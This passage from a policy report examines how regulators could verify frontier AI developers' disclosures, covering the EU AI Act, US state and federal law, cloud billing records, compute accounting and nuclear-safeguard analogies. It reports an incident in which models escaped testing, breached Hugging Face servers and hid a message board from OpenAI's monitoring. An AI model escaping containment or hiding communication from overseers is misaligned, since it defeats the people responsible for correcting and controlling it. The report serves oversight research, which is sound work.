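Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Küsters adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at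 the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has entered service because it escaped from a test.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

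Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies as soon as a developer deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its outputs. That would cover a model that employees use every day, but less clearly one that was only taking a test. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* also points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. OpenAI had not set out to run such a trial, although its model did end up acting on real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

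Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, since the exemption does not exclude tests that go wrong and affect the market. But the Act can still apply to unreleased models, because a developer's duty to notify the Commission about a large model can begin before the main training run.

The dispute also matters less for gathering facts than for imposing fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and must assess the risks of those models and keep them secure. To check that they do, the Commission can reasonably ask how they contain their models, whatever the legal status of the model that escaped. Demanding access to the escaped model would be harder, because Article 92 covers only models that meet the Act's definition. A company that trained a powerful model for its own use and sold nothing in the EU would have grounds to refuse both requests.

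### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on documents that developers must produce without being asked. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

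A published framework gives investigators something to compare with the developer's conduct, but the developer writes it and so decides how specific its promises are. If it promises to complete a particular set of biological-risk tests before every release, investigators can check its records to see whether it did. A promise to consider appropriate testing is so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it.

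Developers may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator two years later therefore knows that a fuller document exists and can ask for it.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the incident might still qualify under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that provision requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach would count.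 SB 53 gives state officials no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand access to a model.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have a similar duty to publish safety protocols, but only 72 hours to report an incident. It also said a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee large developers.

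Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the Act applies to development as well as deployment and relies partly on annual third-party audits. An auditor who spends weeks with a company's records may find something a regulator would not have known to ask about. California's legislators dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53. According to the same commentary, the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment.

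### Federal investigations and bills

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring frontier developers to report on safety, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

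Testimony has an advantage over written answers because an investigator can follow up an evasive reply on the spot. But consumer-protection law mainly concerns how a company treats its customers and what it tells them, so it is poorly suited to finding out much of what an AI regulator needs to know. For example, if a company doesn't sell an internal model and has said nothing about it, the FTC has little to investigate.

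Three major proposals in Congress would create a dedicated regulator within the Commerce Department, with powers to evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

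American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks. An evaluator stationed at an AI developer could hear about a project before anyone outside had reason to send a written request about it. How much evaluators learned would depend on which meetings and systems the law let them access. After a year or two of working alongside the company's staff, they might also come to see things as the company does.

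### What compulsion adds to voluntary disclosure

Küsters observes that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face breach depends on what two companies were willing to disclose, and calls this a weak foundation for a security regime. A company that volunteers information can choose the topics and can stop as soon as the information becomes embarrassing. A formal request lets the regulator choose the topics, which is why the Commission sent one after reading the voluntary documents.

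Without a legal duty to keep records, a developer can delete its training logs before a regulator asks for them and truthfully say that they no longer exist. If the law required developers to keep the logs, not having them would itself be a breach, and the regulator would not have to prove what they had contained. The AI Act's documentation duty covers summaries such as total compute but does not clearly cover the detailed logs behind them, so a regulator that may want those logs should ask for them early.

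Liability for false answers makes lying riskier, especially in a large company, where several people usually prepare a compute figure or test report and any of them could later contradict it. But the risk is real only if someone can show that the answer was false. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those on compute use and test results.

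Legal requirements can also establish who has to answer a regulator. Under Article 92, the people with legal authority to represent a company must provide the access that the Commission requests. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also covers roles inside the company. Its signatories must state in their safety frameworks who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A regulator then knows whom to ask, and a manager who expects the question has a reason to find out the answer, although any fine is still imposed on the company, not the manager.

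### Asking without knowing what exists

Suppose the Commission had asked the developer with 10,000 chips for the logs of its declared 23-day training run. The developer could have complied fully and honestly without mentioning the other 37 days. A better request would cover every job above a certain size, at every site, over a whole year, and require the developer to state each job's purpose. The developer would then have to disclose the other work or give an incomplete answer.

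The regulator needs to set the size limit low enough that splitting a large run into small jobs is easy to notice. A limit of 24,000 chip-hours would be a reasonable choice for these chips. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a job of that size performs about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so a developer would need about 290 jobs just under the limit to conceal 10^25 FLOP of training. A lower limit would make splitting harder but give a small staff more entries to read. The Commission also has to justify its request, and a developer could object that a list of all its large jobs goes beyond what the Commission needs to assess compliance.

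A developer can disclose only what it knows, however well the request is drafted. OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the models' message board, so if a regulator had asked about containment failures in June 2026, an honest reply might have left out much of what the company described in August. The AI Office could learn what to ask about through the channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

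A dishonest developer can also leave a data centre out of its reply. The reply may show no sign of the omission, and the Commission's evaluation powers do not allow it to search for the missing site. The request still has some value because it puts the false answer on record, and an invoice from a cloud company or electricity supplier could later contradict it.

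## Records kept by cloud companies, chip sellers and other third parties

A regulator can check a developer's answers against suppliers' invoices, which the developer did not write. Tax authorities have made this kind of check for decades. Employers report what they pay their staff and banks report the interest they pay their customers, so a tax office can compare a person's return with figures that person did not supply. Economists have measured how much difference these records make.

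### The evidence from tax

The best-known measurement comes from *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people had hidden well under 1% of the income that a third party had also reported, but around 40% of the income that only they had reported. The following year, the authority sent random members of both groups letters threatening an audit. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported.

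The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, finds a similar pattern. According to its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), Americans misreport about 55% of income that is subject to little or no third-party reporting, such as the earnings of non-farm sole proprietors. The rate is 6% where third parties report most of the income, and 1% where they also withhold tax, as employers do with wages. These rates come from tax years 2014–2016 and include an estimate of the misreporting that auditors missed. They are still the latest available because the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

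People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that third-party reporting makes people honest. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) comes closer to isolating the effect by comparing different sales made by the same firm.

In Chile, a firm pays value added tax (VAT) of 19% on the difference between its sales and its purchases. A firm that buys from another firm wants a receipt because it lowers the buyer's tax bill, but the receipt also documents the seller's income. The buyer would gain by overstating the price and the seller by understating it, so neither can lie in its own favour without contradicting the other's books. Ordinary consumers cannot deduct anything, so they have no tax reason to ask for a receipt.

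The Chilean tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them. Pomeranz looked at firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. After the letters, the share of these firms declaring more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier rose by 1.33 percentage points. The share declaring more sales to other firms rose by 0.12 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms probably had little to correct on sales that their customers had already documented.

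A second experiment involved 5,600 very small firms, mostly rural, whose returns suggested evasion. The tax authority told a random half of them that it would audit them. Their suppliers then declared more VAT, but their customers did not. The mechanism predicts this, because a firm that expects an audit starts insisting on receipts for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales. VAT had applied to these firms all along but did little to stop evasion until they expected an audit. Pomeranz therefore calls the common description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading.

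None of these percentages can be applied directly to AI developers, which are few, large and closely watched. The reason third-party records work is still relevant, but a regulator would need to establish whether it holds for the companies that supply developers.

### Whether a cloud bill works like a VAT receipt

A cloud company's bill should be accurate, because the company wants payment for every chip-hour it supplies and the customer doesn't want to pay for more than it received. Suppose the developer in the earlier example rented its 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, but its declared training run accounts for only 5.4 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $28.8 million, while the declared run, which needed about 23 days, would have cost about $10.8 million. The developer could change its own figures to match its declaration, but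 it couldn't change what the cloud company had charged.

Under VAT, a Chilean seller pays more tax if the buyer documents the sale. A cloud company, however, loses nothing if its customer under-declares training compute to an AI regulator. The two companies have opposed interests over the size of the bill but not over what the regulator learns, so the regulator should ask the cloud company for the bill itself rather than a summary written for the regulator. A forged bill would have to match the payment, the cloud company's declared revenue and the customer's declared costs, so the two companies would have to falsify several sets of records together.

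Chile's tax authority also has two methods that an AI regulator could copy. First, it stamps and numbers receipts in advance, so a firm has to explain any that are missing. If cloud companies numbered their large rentals in the same way, a regulator could notice if one was missing from the list. Second, it automatically compares the records it holds and writes each year to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers with the largest discrepancies. It withholds any refund until they explain or correct the discrepancies. An AI regulator would have far fewer to pursue.

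### What cloud companies already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what information cloud companies keep, based on their privacy policies, other public sources and interviews with six of the companies. Cloud companies already have most of the information a regulator would want, because they need it to bill customers and keep their equipment running.

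| Record | What a regulator could infer | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and login locations | Who is responsible for the work | Give false details or rent through another company |
| Number and type of chips | Whether the customer could train a frontier model | Divide the order among suppliers |
| Network layout | Which chips could work together on one job | Spread the job over separate clusters, at a cost in speed |
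| Hours and charges | The most computation the customer could have done | Very difficult without the cloud company's help |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips were busy, and probably whether they were training a model | Change how the job runs, at a cost in speed |

Cloud companies do not normally inspect or keep their customers' code and data, so they cannot say which dataset a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test.

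Billing records are particularly useful for ruling customers out. H100s running without interruption at their full 8-bit speed would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a million chip-hours. A customer billed for fewer chip-hours than that in a year could not have passed the EU's threshold with that supplier's chips. A regulator could rule out the great majority of cloud customers this way without learning anything about their work.

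For the few customers that remain, the bill shows only that they had enough chips, not what they used them for. To find that out, a cloud company would have to look at the chips' activity. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale pre-training to keep chips busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of communication between them, and involve little internet traffic. Chip activity during inference depends more on when customers send requests.

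Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite research in which it distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The method has probably become harder to apply since 2024, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference.

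Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the software with a declaration. A customer renting enough chips for frontier training would say what it planned to do with them, the cloud company would check whether the activity matched, and staff would follow up on unclear cases. For example, a developer might say it was training several small models rather than one large one.

### Proposals for cloud companies and what became of them

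*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies verify the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of compute. Banks already have to do this for their customers. Cloud companies would also keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would be a number of operations, which cloud companies could calculate from the chip-hours they already bill.

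One of Egan and Heim's main concerns was a gap in US export controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because a cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a chip seller can do neither once a chip has left the country.

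Heim and colleagues later proposed that cloud companies, besides keeping records and checking declarations, could also refuse to supply chips for a large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government. They recommended that cloud companies generally keep detailed records to themselves and release them when the law requires, although regulators might want automatic reports of very large runs.

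Part of this was briefly US policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. American developers had to report their own large runs. The order also required companies to disclose the location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The example's cluster has a tenth of that capacity and would not have been covered, although it could exceed the EU's training threshold in about a month.

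The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rules.

The frontier AI laws in force in the EU and California in 2026 require developers, rather than third parties, to report. The European Commission also sends its information requests to developers, so it depends on them for copies of cloud bills. The US Federal Trade Commission can send a civil investigative demand to a company that is not under investigation, so it could obtain a cloud company's records if they were relevant to a consumer-protection case.

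The EU collects some information from data-centre operators for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues describe a rule under which sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. These figures could help a regulator find large sites and notice rapid growth, but they do not identify the customers or their computing jobs.

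### Chip sales, electricity and company accounts

Chip sellers know how many chips of each type they sold to a customer and where they delivered them. Their records also cover developers that have their own data centres. But a sale shows only how much computation the buyer could do. At the speed and utilisation in the example, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 120 training runs at the EU's threshold. The seller cannot tell whether the buyer carried out any of them. Buyers can also resell or move chips, and smuggled chips will not appear under their real owner's name.

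Electricity records can show whether the chips were working, because busy chips use much more power than idle ones. If each of the example's 10,000 chips accounts for 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the whole cluster would draw 14 megawatts. If the developer said that the cluster stood idle for 37 days but the meter showed 14 megawatts throughout, the regulator would have good evidence that the statement was false. The regulator could not use a monthly bill to disprove a claim that the chips were serving customers, which also uses power.

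More detailed power data might show what kind of computing job is running. Heim and colleagues cite research that classified jobs from their power draw alone. However, an electricity supplier usually measures a whole site, where many jobs may be running at once. The supplier's contracts may be more useful as an early warning, because a developer has to arrange power for a large site well before it can train anything there.

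A regulator can also compare what a developer tells it with what the developer tells investors. A developer that wants to play down its computing to a regulator often wants to impress investors with it, and can face legal action for misleading them. However, investor filings usually give spending for the whole company and appear months later. Converting spending into computation also requires a price per chip-hour. At $2, $28.8 million buys the example's 14.4 million chip-hours, but at $4 it buys only half as many.

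Financial auditors can examine a company's contracts, confirm debts directly with suppliers and inspect valuable equipment, but they have no reason to ask whether a chip was training a model or running one. They also concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, and a misdescribed bill of $28.8 million might not matter at a company with billions in revenue. A regulator that wanted an auditor to confirm a developer's chip-hours would have to ask for that specifically and define what to count.

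### Developers that supply themselves

Cloud records are least useful for some of the most important developers. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large data centres of their own, and when they train a model there, no outside cloud company has a billing record of the work.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming it had no customer. Egan and Heim considered this possibility but left it for further research. The rule would ensure the records existed, but they would not be third-party records, since one part of the company would be reporting on another.

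Tax enforcement has the same weakness. A shop that sells to consumers can leave a sale out of its books because the customer doesn't need a receipt. Pomeranz explains that the shop can then hide some of its purchases too, which lets its supplier hide the corresponding sales, and so on up the chain. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre is in much the same position as the shop, because no other party wants a record of the work. The suppliers of its chips and electricity have records, but these show capacity rather than use.

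When a firm employs its owner's daughter, its report of her wages is not independent evidence, because the family as a whole gains if the firm pays her partly in cash. Such arrangements are easier to hide when few people know about them. Pomeranz cites a theory that large firms evade less tax because any of their many employees might inform the authorities. She found that smaller firms responded more strongly to the letters, which is consistent with the theory, but much of that difference seems to arise because small firms sell more to consumers.

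By this reasoning, internal records at a company like Google deserve more trust than those of a family firm, even though no outside party can contradict either. Engineers schedule the work, finance staff allocate its cost, and other teams compete for the same chips, so a false usage report could contradict what dozens of people know. Filing a false report would be safer for the company if few of those people saw it. A regulator could therefore require the managers of the computing clusters to sign the report.

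Partial ownership falls between these cases. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A supplier that shares in a developer's profits has some reason to help the developer avoid delays. But it also has other customers and shareholders, and may have much more to lose than to gain by lying. Regulators should be especially careful when an investor provides computing time in exchange for part of its stake, because there may be no bank payment to compare with the bill.

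### Work split among suppliers

A developer can split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. In the example, it could use 10,000 chips for 20 days at each of three suppliers, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each supplier would provide 4.8 million chip-hours, or about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so none would have to report the developer under a rule that covers customers above 10^25 FLOP.

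Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies record the rate of computation as well as the total. A rule that covered anyone renting 10,000 chips at once would apply to all three rentals. The developer could then rent a third as many chips from each supplier for the full 60 days. This would be slower and harder because the three clusters would have to exchange data during training. That data would be part of the traffic that cloud companies already measure entering and leaving their clusters.

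The more reliable remedy is to add up each customer's use across suppliers. Tax offices do this by giving each taxpayer a number that employers and banks use in their reports. An AI regulator could do the same for customers whose use exceeds a fairly low limit. A developer might rent through companies that appear unrelated, so cloud companies would need to establish who ultimately owns or controls each customer, as banks do for high-risk clients. Suppliers in other countries would also have to take part, much as tax authorities now exchange bank data.

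### Customers' confidentiality

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data unless they need to maintain the service or the law compels them. A regulator can obtain billing records without the company breaking that promise, but the number of chips a developer rents, and when, can still reveal that it is preparing a new model and roughly how large the model will be.

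The problem is more serious when a cloud company also develops AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build models and rent chips to their competitors. If a regulator asked them to work out what a customer is doing from its power use and network traffic, they would have a reason to study a rival's training methods. The regulator could avoid this by having its own staff analyse the data, or by limiting the analysis to cases where the developer's declaration does not match its bill.

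Heim and colleagues note that data-protection law mainly protects individuals, so it places fewer limits on information about companies. Trade secrets still need protection, which is a good reason to keep routine reports short. For each large rental, the regulator needs the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, the dates and the total chip-hours. The cloud company needs these details to bill the customer, so reporting them would not require it to look further into the customer's work.

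## Accounting for all the work done by a known data centre

An invoice for 14.4 million chip-hours shows how much computation a developer paid for, but not what the chips did. A regulator can try to find out through compute accounting, which assigns every chip-hour in a known data centre to a declared job. If the jobs are genuine and too few hours remain for a large training run, the regulator can conclude that no such run took place there. This does not rule out a run in a data centre the regulator doesn't know about.

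### Drawing up the account

The regulator starts with the number of chips and the hours they were active. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the hours with electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. The developer then provides a register of each job's chips, times and purpose, and the regulator subtracts the hours it can confirm from the total.

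In the earlier example, 10,000 chips ran for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and the declared training run accounts for 5.4 million of them. If the developer can show that testing and serving customers took another 8 million, the remaining million would be enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even if the developer had used all of it to train the declared model, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold.

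If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can do much of this arithmetic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up the computation in each customer's jobs and check the total against the hours billed to that customer.

The register only lists claims, so the regulator still has to test them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to rule out a chip's involvement in a large training run. The developer can prove what the chip was doing instead. To check this, inspectors might re-run part of the declared job, read its code, or compare the chip's power use with that recorded during similar work. Alternatively, the developer can show that the chip could not have taken part, for example because its links to other chips are too slow.

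### How many records to check

Re-running every job would take about as much computing as the developer used, so a regulator would check a random sample. If a share f of the records is false and the regulator checks n of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records are false and the regulator checks n records at random, the chance that every record checked is genuine is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find at least one false record with about 95% probability. If 0.1% are false, the same probability requires about 3,000 checks.

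The formula holds only if the regulator recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks give it a 78% chance of finding a false record when 1% of records are false, and it needs about 600 checks for a 95% chance.

Recognition can be difficult because the same model may give slightly different outputs when inspectors re-run it. For instance, chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to repeating inference exactly and think that engineers can remove all of them, partly by recording random settings and using whole-number arithmetic. Until developers remove these obstacles, inspectors will have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and cheating that stays within that tolerance can go undetected.

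Records also vary in how much computing they cover. A developer could put an entire hidden run into one false entry among 10,000, and checking 300 entries at random would find it only 3% of the time. The regulator should therefore draw chip-hours at random and check the job each belongs to, so that larger jobs are more likely to be checked. It should also obtain the complete register, or a digest of it, before drawing the sample. Otherwise the developer could wait to see which jobs were selected and prepare convincing evidence for those alone.

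In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) applies similar mathematics to inspecting chips. Under his proposal, each chip would occasionally save a digest of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. He assumes that a single incriminating digest would prove a violation, which requires logs that the developer cannot forge. For a developer with 100,000 chips and a limit of roughly 10^25 FLOP per training run, he calculates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 24,000 inspections a year would be needed.

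### The effect of scale

An account that explains 99% of a data centre's work can still leave out enough computation to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a 100,000-chip cluster, the unexplained 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

The regulator should therefore start by working out what share of the cluster's capacity a run of the size it wants to catch would use. The table then shows how many random checks would give a 95% chance of finding such a run, if it lasted all year and every check worked.

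| Hidden run | In a cluster of 100,000 chips | In a cluster of 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 0.8% of capacity, about 380 checks | 0.08% of capacity, about 3,800 checks |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 8% of capacity, about 37 checks | 0.8% of capacity, about 380 checks |

With a fixed threshold, the number of checks grows in proportion to the cluster's size. Several hundred checks a year seems manageable for a specialised agency, but several thousand would be a lot for the AI Office's 40 safety staff.

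### Hours that don't match operations

A developer can hide computation even in a register of genuine jobs by exaggerating how long they took. Suppose the declared run in the example reached 40% utilisation but the developer reports 20%. The run would then appear to need 10.8 million chip-hours instead of 5.4 million, and the developer could use the difference to train a second model of the same size. Inspectors would not detect this by re-running part of the job and comparing the results, because the results would match.

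Baker and colleagues regard this as a core problem. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, and a regulator cannot easily deduce it from outside measurements. They suggest crediting each job only with the hours that an efficient operator would have needed. This removes most of the room for developers to pad their hours, but it penalises honest developers whose engineering is worse than average. If the regulator assumed 50% utilisation and the developer achieved 40%, about 1.1 million chip-hours of honest work would go unexplained. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by basing the assumed utilisation on what similar clusters have achieved and helping developers to reach it.

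Recomputation causes a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated many calculations to save memory. A second job could produce the same excess. A regulator could estimate the total from the chips' power use and cap the amount of repetition it accepts. However, the energy per operation varies with chip temperature, number format and memory traffic.

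A 5% error in any of these estimates would be small by engineering standards, but on the 100,000-chip cluster it amounts to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for six training runs at the EU's threshold.

### How nuclear inspectors deal with measurement error

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The operator declares how much plutonium the plant held at the start of a period, how much came in and how much went out. Inspectors subtract the amount they measure from the amount that should remain, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error.

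The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, or roughly enough for a bomb. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains why this is hard at a large plant. The IAEA used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect as follows:

Detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement error × plutonium handled between inventories

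The factor of 3.29 comes from requiring a 95% chance of detecting a real loss while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm, each of which adds 1.645 standard deviations. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller applied the formula to the plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan, assuming a 1% error and one inventory a year. He found that the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly inventories would reduce this to about 20 kilograms a month, which is still too much, and a thief could stay below that limit by taking a little every month.

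Large discrepancies have occurred. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received. Japan later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, though Lyman questions how it could know these figures so precisely. The IAEA confirmed that past measurements had been wrong but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

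Inspectors responded partly by making more measurements of their own. At the first reprocessing plant the IAEA inspected, in New York State in 1969, inspectors mostly watched the operator's instruments and wrote down the readings (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*). At Rokkasho, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run an on-site laboratory since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

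Inspectors also made it harder for operators to falsify data consistently. At a small German plant, they copied the charts from 25 tanks, so the operator would have had to coordinate false readings across many of them to hide a diversion. A data-centre regulator could similarly compare power, cooling and network traffic. The regulator should specify its meters before construction, because the IAEA once learned of new plants only six months before they opened and had to fit its equipment into finished buildings.

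The inspectors' sampling methods also transfer well to data centres. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly to find large losses from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to find small losses from many. The IAEA accepts a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material. An AI regulator could check the power records of every job and re-run only a few hundred jobs.

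Unlike missing plutonium, an unexplained chip-hour cannot be recovered later, however much money is spent. At a Japanese fuel plant, about 69 kilograms of plutonium had gone missing from the accounts by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, which reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms.

### Chips that could not have trained a large model

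Limits on the links between chips avoid most of these problems, because the regulator no longer needs to know how efficiently the chips worked. In large-scale training, groups of chips process different data and then exchange very large updates to the weights. During inference, a group of chips holding a complete copy of the model only has to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how much bandwidth groups of 128 chips would need for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. Inference would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. To allow for training methods that exchange smaller updates less often, Scher and Thiergart divide the training figure by 10,000, which gives about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest an illustrative limit of one megabit (125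 kilobytes) per second, which would leave enough bandwidth for text and make such training about 100 times slower.

Inspectors could enforce the limit with ordinary network equipment, cameras and physical checks, without seeing any code. They might have to put each group in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the developer had hidden a transmitter inside. The limit would also inconvenience honest developers. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the regulator would have to allow occasional periods of fast transfer and monitor what was transferred. Models that work with images or video might not be usable under the limit.

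Training methods that need less communication have advanced considerably since Scher and Thiergart published their estimate in 2024. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers pre-trained over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that they compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. He also models large training runs over 100-megabit-per-second links, comparable to a home internet connection. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which a new method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than the usual one.

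A regulator can therefore no longer clear a group of chips only because its links are slower than those in a normal data centre. The proposed limit is one hundredth of the speed Rahman considers, so his results do not show that it would fail. But they reduce the safety margin, and a regulator that relied on such a limit would have to review it often.

### Telling training from inference

Most data centres will have fast links, so the regulator will need some other way to tell what their chips are doing. During training, chips usually repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at high power and then using less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for this rhythm in the readings of a single meter for the whole site. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected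 at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day, so a regulator would need to combine observations over longer periods.

The study also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle defeated the software. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training this way also took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. The study's main weakness is that all the power data came from a simulation. Any other work with a similar rhythm will also set off the alarm.

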